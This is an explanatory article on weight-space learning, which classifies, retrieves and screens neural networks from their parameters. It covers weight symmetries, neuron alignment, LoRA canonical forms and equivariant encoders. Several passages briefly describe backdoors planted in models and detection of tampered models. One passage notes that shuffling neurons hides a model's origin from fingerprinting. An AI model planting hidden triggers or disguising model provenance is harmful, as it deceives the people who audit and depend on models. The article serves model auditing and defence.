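# Learning from neural network weights: classifying, searching and screening trained models by their parameters

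## What does it mean to treat a trained network's weights as data?

Weight-space learning is a branch of machine learning in which each example is a trained neural network. A weight-space method learns from many networks, much as an image classifier learns from many pictures. Its input is each network's weights, the numbers set during training. From these it may estimate how accurate a network is, what data it was trained on, which other models resemble it, or whether somebody has tampered with it. Researchers first tried this on a large scale in 2020, with small image classifiers, and have since begun to apply it to models from public repositories.

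### A network in nine numbers

A neural network is a function made of simple arithmetic units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds one more adjustable number (the bias) and passes on the result, often after a non-linear step. One common step, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Here is a complete network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two units in a middle or "hidden" layer, and one output, y:

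h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)

h₂ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)

y = 1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0

For inputs of 0 or 1, the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0. With both inputs at 1, for instance, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so y = 2 − 2 = 0. The nine adjustable numbers are the network's weights, or parameters (the term covers the biases too). In a fixed order, with the hidden layer's multipliers first, then its biases, then the output unit's multipliers and bias, they form a vector:

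θ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0)

The layout of units and connections is the network's architecture. Once the architecture is known, θ determines the function completely.

These numbers are set by training, which starts from random values. It compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on example data, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times. A checkpoint is a saved file holding the weights at one moment of this process. For *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 image classifiers and saved each at 20 moments, producing 320,000 checkpoints. They treat each checkpoint as a point in "weight space", which has one axis per weight. The weight space of the network above has nine axes, theirs have between about 20,000 and 390,000, and those of large language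 models have billions.

A network's architecture usually comes separately from its weights. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, a small configuration file lists details such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. The site's standard software builds an empty network from that file before loading any weights (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*).

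### The general set-up

The dataset is a set of pairs (θᵢ, yᵢ). Each θᵢ holds the weights of one target network, meaning a network under examination, and yᵢ is a label: its test accuracy, say, or the name of its training dataset. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) uses a list of yes-or-no attributes as the label, so that one network can have several properties at once. A survey from March 2026, by Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, writes the method in two steps:

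z = φ(θ), then y = g(z)

The encoder φ turns the weights into an embedding z, a fixed-length vector that represents the model. The predictor g then estimates the label from z. Researchers fit the predictor, and often the encoder too, on networks with known labels, then test the estimates on held-out networks.

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) tried a very simple encoder in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*. It computes seven statistics of the whole weight vector: the mean, the variance, the minimum, the three quartiles and the maximum. For the nine-number network, it gives z ≈ (0.22, 1.06, −2, 0, 1, 1, 1). It also reduces a network with thousands of weights to seven numbers, so the same predictor can take both. This embedding discards nearly all the information in the weights, including the position of each one, and whether the remainder is enough depends on the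 label. More elaborate encoders are themselves neural networks.

To train a predictor, someone must already know the labels of the example networks, usually because they trained those networks or measured their behaviour. The predictor learns regularities among networks that people actually train, which are a tiny part of all possible sets of weights. Unterthiner and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of the task, judging a predictor only on weights that training can produce. Good results on the original collection are weak evidence that the predictor will work on a network from an unfamiliar training recipe.

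For yes-or-no labels, the usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative. Suppose a tampering detector gives two tampered models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.6 and 0.1. It orders three of the four tampered-clean pairs correctly, missing only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

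AUROC makes detectors easy to compare because it requires no cut-off between "suspicious" and "fine", but it ignores how rare the positives are. For example, a detector might flag nine of the ten tampered models in a repository of 10,000, along with 5% of the clean ones. Its AUROC would look excellent, but it would raise about 500 false alarms alongside the nine correct ones.

### Two other ways to examine a model

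The most familiar way to learn about a model is to run it and look at its outputs. This requires suitable inputs, enough computing power to process them, and, for measuring accuracy, correct answers to compare with. Testing is hard to improve on when good test data exist. Unterthiner and colleagues concede that measuring accuracy on held-out examples would probably be a very strong baseline for their own task. They used weights alone mainly to understand training better, and they list saved computation as a minor advantage.

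Testing can miss a behaviour that depends on an input the tester does not think to try. The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a text. A tester can run a million inputs without the trigger and find nothing unusual.

We can look more closely by recording the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output. In the small network these are h₁ and h₂. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce an output of 0, but the activations are (0, 0) for the first and (2, 1) for the second, so recordings can separate cases that outputs cannot. Recording activations still requires running the model on inputs, and the results depend on which inputs are chosen. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth,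 2021) gives this dependence as a reason for working with weights. A part of the network that responds only to a trigger may not show up in the recordings either.

Reading the weights directly requires no inputs and no knowledge of a trigger, and it can take little compute. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe a tool that traces which model descends from which. For a language model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a roughly 15-gigabyte file and finishes in about two minutes on a laptop. They note that a rival method, which compares activations, has stronger published results on disguised models but must run both models on a graphics processor.

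An examiner who treats weights as data must have the weight file, which rules out models that a company offers only through an online service, and usually needs other networks to compare it with. Some facts about a model also leave no usable mark in its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's outputs. The new model copies the behaviour but none of the weights, so their tool cannot detect the distillation.

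### Zoos, base models and adapters

Early work relied on model zoos, which are collections of trained networks, usually built to serve as datasets. The builder of a zoo chooses the settings for every network, so many labels are already known. The Small CNN Zoo of Unterthiner and colleagues holds about 120,000 convolutional networks, a type suited to images, with 4,970 weights each. They trained the networks on four image datasets and chose the learning rate, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and other settings at random. One of the zoos built by Schürholt and colleagues contains 1,000 smaller networks, with 100 weights each, which distinguish four Tetris shapes in images of 4 by 4 pixels and differ only in their random seed.

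Small networks are practical to train in such numbers, but they represent useful models poorly. On greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best network in the Small CNN Zoo reached 56% accuracy, far below the state of the art even in 2020.

Most developers of the models that people download start from a base model, a general model that somebody else has already trained, and train it further for their own purpose. The result is called a fine-tune. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's gives the weight difference, which isolates what the further training changed. This is useful because fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the weights of fine-tunes of the same base typically have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

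A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter stores a weight difference compactly as two thin matrices, B and A, and the user adds their product, BA, to the unchanged base weights. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the full difference has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for that layer, less than 1% as many. Adapters suit weight-space learning because they are small and contain only the change. One of the zoos that Han and colleagues list has 60,000 adapters for an image generator, each tuned to a single picture from a collection of celebrity portraits.

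Derived models can have descendants too. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 derivatives of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, over five generations. Of the eighteen models made directly from it, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantised copies, which store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. A model can also have more than one parent, because developers merge models, for example by averaging their weights.

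### Why the weight file matters as evidence

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. Very little is recorded about most of them. In *ModelLakeFishing*, Liu, Dong and Miller (2026) collected 3,016,439 models but found only 247,803 results for a particular model on a particular dataset. Even if each result were for a different model, fewer than one in twelve models would have one.

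The better-supported estimates are that about a third of models lack a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's uses, performance and limits. Laufer and colleagues requested the card of each of 1.86 million models and found that 67% had one. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found that just over 31% had none in March 2025. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, by Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), gives higher shares without a card, over 60% in one place and over 50% in another. The models without cards are mostly less popular ones. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models.

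A model card may still omit what a user needs to know. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of models have a reported accuracy and fewer than 30% have a named parent model. Some missing details can be inferred without examining the weights. Ajibode and colleagues predicted the type of a language model with 97.7% accuracy from its configuration file and the tags on its page. However, two models with identical configuration files can have learned entirely different things.

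No one checks what uploaders write about a model's parentage either. In July 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. The group had measured the spread of the weights in each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of measurements. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over that number for days before anyone compared it with the correlations for unrelated models, which are roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Similar weights are evidence of descent only to the extent that unrelated models lack the similarity, so even a dispute about two models requires data on many. In their own test, Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 models of documented parentage with eight candidate parents and obtained an AUROC of 1.0, meaning that all 13 true pairs scored above all 107 false ones. The sample was small,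 however, and did not include models whose makers were trying to hide their origin.

### From two papers to a field

The idea of training one model to examine others predates its use on neural networks. Eilertsen and colleagues cite earlier work by Ateniese and others, who trained a classifier on simpler statistical models to infer facts about those models' undisclosed training data. Two papers in February 2020 independently showed that information can be extracted from the weights of neural networks. Unterthiner and colleagues predicted accuracy from the weights, and Eilertsen and colleagues recovered details of the training set-up, such as the dataset and the optimiser. Both methods needed labelled networks to train their predictors. In 2021 Schürholt and colleagues introduced self-supervised embeddings, for which the encoder learns from the weights alone, for instance by compressing and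 reconstructing them.

Related work has gone by several names, and Han and colleagues proposed "weight space learning" as a common one. Their survey divides the field into understanding weights (their geometry, and how different weights can give the same function), representing them as embeddings, and generating new ones. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can analyse and edit weights, has adopted this division. Han and colleagues caution that most methods have so far been shown to work only on small or medium-sized networks. *Weight Space Learning*, the abstract of an invited talk at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the move from small model zoos to public repositories among the field's main challenges.

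Embeddings have three uses that can help people decide whether to adopt or trust a model. In classification, a predictor uses the embedding to identify a property of the model, such as the dataset it was trained on. A predictor can estimate quantities such as accuracy the same way. Retrieval takes a query, which may be another model, and returns the models whose embeddings are closest to it. Anomaly detection measures how far a model departs from a reference collection to find backdoored or otherwise altered models. It must do this without flagging every unaltered model that has an unusual training history.

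## Why can very different weights be the same model?

A network's weights determine its function, but the function does not determine the weights. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units (or neurons) and no biases:

f(x) = v·ReLU(Wx), with W = [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and v = [3, 1]

Each row of W holds one neuron's incoming weights, and v holds the outgoing ones. The first neuron computes ReLU(x₁), which the output multiplies by 3, and the second computes ReLU(2x₂), which the output multiplies by 1. Swapping the neurons changes W to [[0, 2], [1, 0]] and v to [1, 3]. The output adds the same two terms in the opposite order, so it is the same for every input. But the flattened weight vectors are (1, 0, 0, 2, 3, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3). They lie 4.24 apart, which is more than the length of either vector (3.87), and their cosine similarity is only 0.4.

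The swap is an example of a weight symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the network's function f unchanged. A transformation g is a symmetry if f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and all inputs x. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that symmetries form a mathematical group, so any symmetry can be undone, and applying two in succession gives another symmetry. A network's symmetries depend on its architecture.

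### Reordering, rescaling and flipping signs

The neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing the model's output if they all apply the same non-linear function. If P is the matrix that reorders them, the layer's weights W₁ become PW₁, its biases b₁ become Pb₁, and the next layer's weights W₂ become W₂Pᵀ, so that each outgoing weight follows its neuron. A layer of n neurons has n! orders, and each layer can be reordered independently. One layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, and two hidden layers of 32 have about 7 × 10⁷⁰. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Only the random seed determines which of these equivalent versions a training run produces.

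ReLU adds a continuous symmetry. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the function. With c = 10 for the first neuron of the example, W becomes [[10, 0], [0, 2]] and v becomes [0.3, 1]. This moves the weights by 9.4, and increasing c can move them arbitrarily far.

Some networks use tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. Tanh is odd, meaning tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ such sign patterns, in addition to the n! ways of ordering its neurons.

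For tanh networks, this list is complete under known conditions, so two networks that compute the same function differ only by reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks can have further, "hidden" symmetries. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a neuron ReLU(ax + b), which outputs zero for every x when (a, b) is (0, 0) or (0, −1), though no rescaling turns one pair into the other. For most other architectures, nobody knows whether the list is complete.

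Some changes to the weights preserve the outputs only on particular data. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) construct a family of such changes for a batch of k inputs: one neuron changes freely, and the outgoing weights of k others compensate so that their combined output on the batch stays fixed. They also found such changes in pretrained language-model architectures by automated search. These changes are not strict symmetries, because the two networks may differ on other inputs, but they mean that networks that agree on a test set can still have very different weights.

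### Attention layers and LoRA adapters

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose characteristic component is the attention layer. It contains several "heads" that work in parallel, and each head decides how much one token (a word or part of a word) should draw on another. For tokens with vectors x and y, a head computes a query xW_q and a key yW_k, and scores the pair by their dot product:

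(xW_q)(yW_k)ᵀ = x(W_qW_kᵀ)yᵀ

An attention head's query and key matrices, W_q and W_k, affect its attention scores only through the product W_qW_kᵀ. For any invertible matrix U, replacing W_q with W_qU and W_k with W_k(U⁻¹)ᵀ gives W_qUU⁻¹W_kᵀ, which is the same product. We can similarly transform the value and output matrices, which carry information from the attended tokens to the head's output, without changing their product. We can also reorder the heads without changing the model's output.

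The query-key freedom shrinks in models with rotary positional encoding, a common way of marking word order. This encoding inserts a rotation between W_q and W_kᵀ. The rotation depends on the distance between the tokens, and U must commute with it at every distance. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proved that U can then only rotate and stretch fixed pairs of coordinates, and that, outside exceptional cases, the layer has no other symmetries. For a head of width 128, this leaves U with 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The value-output freedom is unaffected. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for compressing language models, uses rotations of the value and output matrices and ignores the query-key rotations as too few to be useful.

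*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a further symmetry that involves the whole transformer. With a suitable normalisation step, one can rotate the vectors that pass between layers, and rotate every layer's matrices to match, without changing the model's output.

The algebra also holds in real models. *SELF* (2025), which proposes a fingerprint for language models, reports a reordering that substantially changed the query and key matrices but shifted the model's raw output scores by only 8.21 × 10⁻⁵. The shift would be zero in exact arithmetic.

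LoRA adapters have the same kind of symmetry as attention heads. Only the product BA of an adapter's two matrices affects the model, and (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix G. Every adapter therefore has infinitely many equivalent versions, whatever the symmetries of the model it modifies.

### One point for each set of equivalent weights

Mathematicians handle this redundancy by grouping weights that symmetries can turn into one another. Each group is called an equivalence class, and in the quotient space each class is a single point. If swapping the two neurons were the only symmetry of the two-neuron network, its quotient space would be the six-dimensional weight space folded in half, with each network lying on top of its swapped copy.

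An encoder is invariant if it gives every member of an equivalence class the same embedding, in effect treating each class as a single point in the quotient space. A system that predicts accuracy should have an invariant output. A system that scores each neuron should instead be equivariant, meaning that reordering the neurons reorders their scores in the same way.

A good encoder has to ignore the symmetries and little else. Invariance alone is easy. The seven summary statistics of Unterthiner and colleagues do not change under reordering, because they ignore position. But they also fail to separate networks that compute different outputs. If we swap the rows of W in the example without swapping the entries of v, the seven statistics stay the same, while the output at input (1, 0) falls from 3 to 1.

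Methods that work on raw weight vectors run into trouble in three ways:

- **Distance.** The swapped copy is 4.24 away from the original. Setting v₂ to 0 moves the vector by only 1, yet the resulting network ignores its second input entirely. A search by raw distance would rank the damaged network as the closer match.
- **Averaging.** The average of the original and its copy has W = [[0.5, 1], [0.5, 1]] and v = [2, 2]. At input (1, 0) it outputs 2, where both originals output 3. Its two neurons are now identical, so it has lost the distinction between the inputs that both originals had.
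- **Classification.** A classifier that reads flattened weights treats the fourth number as the same feature in every network, although it may belong to a different neuron in each. It must learn from examples that the order is irrelevant, and no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of the orders.

In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on classification using adapters trained on celebrity portraits. When they removed the step that resolves the BG, G⁻¹A ambiguity and gave their encoder the raw matrices, its scores fell sharply, nearly to the level of encoders that don't account for the symmetry.

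### Aligning the neurons first

One remedy is to reorder the neurons of one network to match those of another before comparing them. The weight-matching algorithm in *Git Re-Basin* does this one layer at a time. It scores every pair of neurons, one from each network, by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. In the example, pairing the neurons by position gives a total of 6, and pairing them crosswise gives 15, so the algorithm undoes the swap. In a deeper network, reordering one layer changes the scores in its neighbours, so the algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly until nothing changes.

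Finding the best overall ordering is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, so no known fast method solves it in every case. The layer-by-layer approximation takes seconds to a few minutes. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried matching neurons by their activations, which requires data, and learning the ordering by gradient descent, which gave the best results but took far more computation.

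Researchers test an alignment by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measuring the loss (the error that training minimises) along the way. The loss barrier is the largest rise above the loss at the two ends. Ainsworth and colleagues reduced it to zero for pairs of wide ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the barrier fell by 67%. Relatively thin networks still had a barrier even on CIFAR-10.

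Reordering neurons is not enough to match two transformers. The table gives the loss barriers that Theus and colleagues measured between pairs of independently trained small transformers. Their learned matching includes the rotation between layers.

| Method | Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Language model (GPT-2 type) |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
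| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Tran and colleagues align attention by matching the heads, then finding the best matrix U within each matched pair. In tests where only the first attention layer differed, the full method cut the barrier to roughly 7–12% of its unaligned size. But a barrier remained, despite extensive searches, when they retrained whole models from new random weights on large datasets.

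Entezari and others conjectured that, up to reordering, ordinary training nearly always finds the same region of good solutions. The results for wide image networks support this conjecture. Those for large transformers are only weak evidence against it, because nobody can check all the orderings or certify that an alignment is the best one. The distance left between two models after alignment may therefore reflect a real difference or a failure to find the best alignment.

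Aligning a whole collection takes even more computation. A thousand networks form 499,500 pairs, so in practice researchers align them all to a common reference, and the result depends on which reference they choose. One algorithm aligns each network to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticises this approach because the average of unaligned networks may work badly, as in the two-neuron example. It proposes merging models pair by pair in stages instead, which takes more computation.

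### Canonical forms, augmentation and built-in symmetry

A canonical form avoids the need for a reference by using a fixed rule to select one representative from each equivalence class. For the two-neuron network, we could rescale each neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, then sort the neurons by outgoing weight, largest first. The original, the swapped copy and every rescaled copy all become (1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 2). This takes little computation, but the result can be unstable. If two outgoing weights are 2.00 and 2.01, a tiny change in training can reverse their order and change the canonical vector sharply. Sorting also does not guarantee that neurons with similar roles in different networks end up in the same position.

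For attention heads, one can use the product W_qW_kᵀ directly, since it is the same for every equivalent pair of matrices. But with token vectors of length 4,096 and a head of width 128, the product has 16 times as many entries as the two matrices together.

Augmentation trains the encoder on randomly reordered or rescaled copies of each network, all with the same label, so that it learns to give them similar outputs. This works with any encoder and any symmetry we can write down, but it lengthens training and the invariance is only approximate. For a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, a million copies would cover fewer than one in 10⁶⁴ of the possible neuron orders, so the encoder has to generalise to the rest. The survey by Han and colleagues describes a variant that creates new training examples by interpolating between two networks, usually after aligning them.

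The remaining option is to build the symmetry into the encoder, so that its output is exactly invariant or equivariant whatever it has learned. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) derived every linear layer that is invariant or equivariant to reordering the neurons in fully connected networks. The resulting encoder did significantly better than baselines that used augmentation or alignment. However, each new architecture or symmetry requires new mathematics, and the design restricts which operations the encoder may use. Navon and colleagues left rescaling for future work.

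### The canonical form of a LoRA update

For adapters, a canonical form is both exact and cheap. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here ΔW = BA is the weight difference, and r is the number of columns of B. The vectors v₁, v₂, … are mutually perpendicular input directions of length 1, and u₁, u₂, … are output directions with the same properties. For each i, the matrix multiplies the part of its input along vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 therefore measure how strongly the matrix acts in each direction. The decomposition depends only on ΔW, so every pair BG and G⁻¹A gives the same one.

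Computing it from the full ΔW would be slow. In *W2T*, Han and colleagues work from the thin matrices instead:

1. Apply a QR decomposition to each, B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂. The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ have length 1 and are perpendicular, and R₁ and R₂ are small r × r matrices.
2. Substitute these into the product: ΔW = BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ. The r × r matrix in the middle, M = R₁R₂ᵀ, contains all the singular values.
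3. Decompose M as ÛΣV̂ᵀ, where Σ has the singular values on its diagonal.
4. Set U = Q₁Û and V = Q₂V̂, so that ΔW = UΣVᵀ. Multiplying by Q₁ or Q₂ preserves lengths and angles, so the columns of U and V still have length 1 and are still perpendicular. They are the output and input directions of ΔW.

In their timing test this took 0.78 milliseconds, against 73 for decomposing ΔW directly, a 93-fold speed-up.

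With r = 1, we can do the calculation by hand. Let B be the column (3, 4) and A the row (4, 3), so that ΔW = [[12, 9], [16, 12]]. B and A both have length 5, so the QR step gives Q₁ = (0.6, 0.8) with R₁ = 5, and Q₂ = (0.8, 0.6) with R₂ = 5. Then M = 25, and the canonical form is σ = 25, u = (0.6, 0.8), v = (0.8, 0.6).

Refactoring the adapter with G = −2 changes B to (−6, −8) and A to (−2, −1.5). Their product is unchanged, but the flattened vectors of the two versions have a cosine similarity of −0.86, so identical updates would look nearly opposite in a raw comparison. The new lengths are 10 and 2.5, so M is still 25, but the directions become u = (−0.6, −0.8) and v = (−0.8, −0.6).

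Flipping the signs of u and v together leaves their product the same, which is called the sign ambiguity. A convention resolves it, such as making the largest-magnitude entry of each u positive. Two equal singular values are harder to handle, because the matrix then determines only the plane that their directions span, and any perpendicular pair in that plane is equally valid. Exact ties are rare in trained adapters, but near-ties cause a similar problem, because a small change in the weights can then rotate the directions substantially.

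### Why fine-tunes of one base line up

Comparing raw weights often works for models fine-tuned from the same base. Each fine-tune starts with the base model's neurons in the same order, and training makes only small changes to their weights, so neuron 17 of a layer in one model corresponds to neuron 17 of that layer in the others. Gradient descent does not push two neurons to swap places, because their weights would have to change a lot (a distance of 4.24 in the example) and the networks on the straight line between the two arrangements work badly.

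Measurements on language models fit this account. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.089 between the weights of LLaMA-2 7B and OpenLLaMA, which were trained independently, and 0.158 between those of LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Four fine-tuned models were far more similar to their base models. Shuffling the hidden neurons in the fine-tuned models' feed-forward layers, which does not change what the models do, lowered this similarity by 0.93 to 0.99, so nearly all of it depended on the neurons being in the same order.

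A common base also makes averaging likely to work, but does not guarantee it. Ainsworth and colleagues cite work that achieved state-of-the-art ImageNet results by averaging the weights of many fine-tuned models without aligning them. They also cite evidence that a barrier can appear between fine-tuned models.

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can easily destroy the shared order by shuffling the model's neurons, which doesn't affect its performance. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports tests of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A method that compares weights position by position performed clearly worse after the shuffling, while methods built on permutation-invariant quantities remained stable.

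Sharing a base model makes LoRA adapters only partly comparable. The rows and columns of ΔW correspond to the base model's coordinates, so full updates, and the directions u and v, can be compared across adapters of that base. The inner dimension, which B and A share, has no counterpart in the base model. Its coordinates can differ between training runs, so the raw B and A matrices of two adapters are not necessarily aligned.

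## How can one network take another network's weights as input?

There are four main kinds of encoder. The simplest computes summary statistics of each layer. The second and third kinds take in every weight and account for the fact that hidden neurons can be reordered without changing what the network computes. One does this with specially designed layers, and the other by treating the target network as a graph. The fourth kind runs chosen inputs through the target network and uses only its outputs.

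Two tasks have become shared tests for these designs. In one, the encoder receives only the weights of a network that represents a single image, and has to classify the image. This kind of network, called an implicit neural representation (INR), takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the brightness there, so evaluating it at every point reproduces the image. Navon and colleagues trained one INR for each image in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 pictures of clothing. Each INR has 1,185 weights and was trained from its own random starting point. For each collection, they used 55,000 INRs for training, 5,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing. Both collections have ten equally common classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

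The other task is to rank small image classifiers by their accuracy. One test set is the greyscale CIFAR-10 part of the Small CNN Zoo, whose networks all have the same architecture. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues, 2024) added the CNN Wild Park, which has 117,241 checkpoints from 2,800 networks that differ in depth, width, filter size, non-linear functions and connections between layers. The usual score is Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that the predictor orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A τ of 0.8 means it orders 90% of the pairs correctly.

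### Summary statistics

The usual statistics encoder computes the seven statistics of Unterthiner and colleagues for each layer, once for its weights and once for its biases. A four-layer network becomes a list of 7 × 2 × 4 = 56 numbers. A standard predictor, such as a set of decision trees, then estimates the label from the list. On the Small CNN Zoo, predictors based on simple statistics reached an R² above 0.98, meaning they accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy.

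These statistics don't depend on the weights' positions, so reordering the neurons does not change them, but they also contain no information about which neurons each weight connects. Rescaling the neurons does change them.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) compared the statistics with a graph encoder that takes in every weight. The statistics ranked the greyscale CIFAR-10 classifiers nearly as well as the encoder did, with a τ of 0.914 against 0.935. But they identified digits from INRs only 39.8% of the time, against 92.3% for the encoder. This is probably because good and bad training leave different overall distributions of weights, whereas the content of a picture depends on how individual weights work together.

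### Layers that respect neuron order

Flattening the weights into one long vector keeps all the information and lets an ordinary network take them as input. Navon and colleagues tried this on the digit INRs and got 17.6% accuracy, worse than with the statistics. The 55,000 training examples were far too few for an ordinary network to learn that neuron order is irrelevant.

In early 2023 they and Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, worked out which linear layers respect neuron order automatically. The argument is easiest to follow for a single weight matrix W whose rows and columns can both be reordered. A general linear layer computes each entry of its output as a weighted sum of all the entries of W:

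F(W)ᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ θ(i, j; k, l) · Wₖₗ

The coefficient θ(i, j; k, l) determines how strongly the input entry in row k and column l affects the output entry in row i and column j. Equivariance requires that reordering the rows and columns of W reorders the output in the same way. The coefficient must therefore stay the same when we move both entries to their new positions. Since a reordering can take any row to any other row, and any column to any other column, the coefficient can depend only on whether the two entries share a row and whether they share a column. This leaves four cases: the same entry, another entry in the same row, another entry in the same column, and an entry that shares neither. Each case has one coefficient, and we can regroup the sums into averages:

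F(W)ᵢⱼ = a·Wᵢⱼ + b·(mean of row i) + c·(mean of column j) + d·(mean of all entries)

For a 32 × 32 matrix, an unrestricted linear layer has 1,048,576 coefficients. The equivariant layer has four, whatever the size of the matrix.

The matrix W = [[1, 2], [3, 6]] has row means 1.5 and 4.5, column means 2 and 4, and overall mean 3. With a = 1, b = 2, c = −1 and d = 1, the top-left output is 1 + 2·1.5 − 2 + 3 = 5. The same calculation for the other three entries gives F(W) = [[5, 4], [13, 14]]. Swapping the rows of W gives [[3, 6], [1, 2]]. The row means swap too, the other means stay the same, and the output becomes [[13, 14], [5, 4]], which is the earlier output with its rows swapped.

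In a complete network, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the two neighbouring matrices together, so the equivariant layer can also combine information from both. In the equivariant layer of Zhou and colleagues, the new value of the weight from neuron k to neuron j in the next layer is a weighted sum of its old value, the mean weight entering k, the mean leaving k, the mean entering j, the mean leaving j, and the overall mean of every matrix in the network. They proved that every linear map that respects the reordering of neurons in all layers has this form, with similar terms for the biases. For an INR from the shared test, which has three weight matrices with 1,120 weights in total, this layer has 22 coefficients, while an unrestricted layer would have about 1.25 million.

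A single layer of this kind can compute little, so the encoder stacks several, with a non-linear function such as ReLU between them. Applying the same function to every entry preserves equivariance. The encoder also represents each weight with several numbers instead of one, so that successive layers can describe its role in more detail. To get an embedding, the encoder averages these numbers over each matrix, which makes the result invariant, and passes the averages to an ordinary network.

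The target network's inputs and outputs have fixed meanings, so swapping the two coordinates of an INR would turn the picture on its side. DWSNets, the encoder of Navon and colleagues, therefore treats only hidden neurons as reorderable. This is exact, but the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs. Zhou and colleagues also built a smaller version that treats all neurons as reorderable and attaches markers to the inputs and outputs to tell them apart. On INRs of CIFAR-10 photographs, the smaller version scored 46.6% against the exact version's 44.1%, with 35% as many parameters. The exact version was better at ranking the greyscale CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a τ of 0.934 against 0.922.

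They also removed every term except a·Wᵢⱼ, so that the layer processed each weight without regard to the others. This nearly tripled the error when the task was to edit an INR's weights so that it drew a thicker digit. But when the encoder had to predict which 5% of an untrained network's weights to keep, the reduced layer did as well as the full one. The relations between weights therefore seem to matter much more for some tasks than for others.

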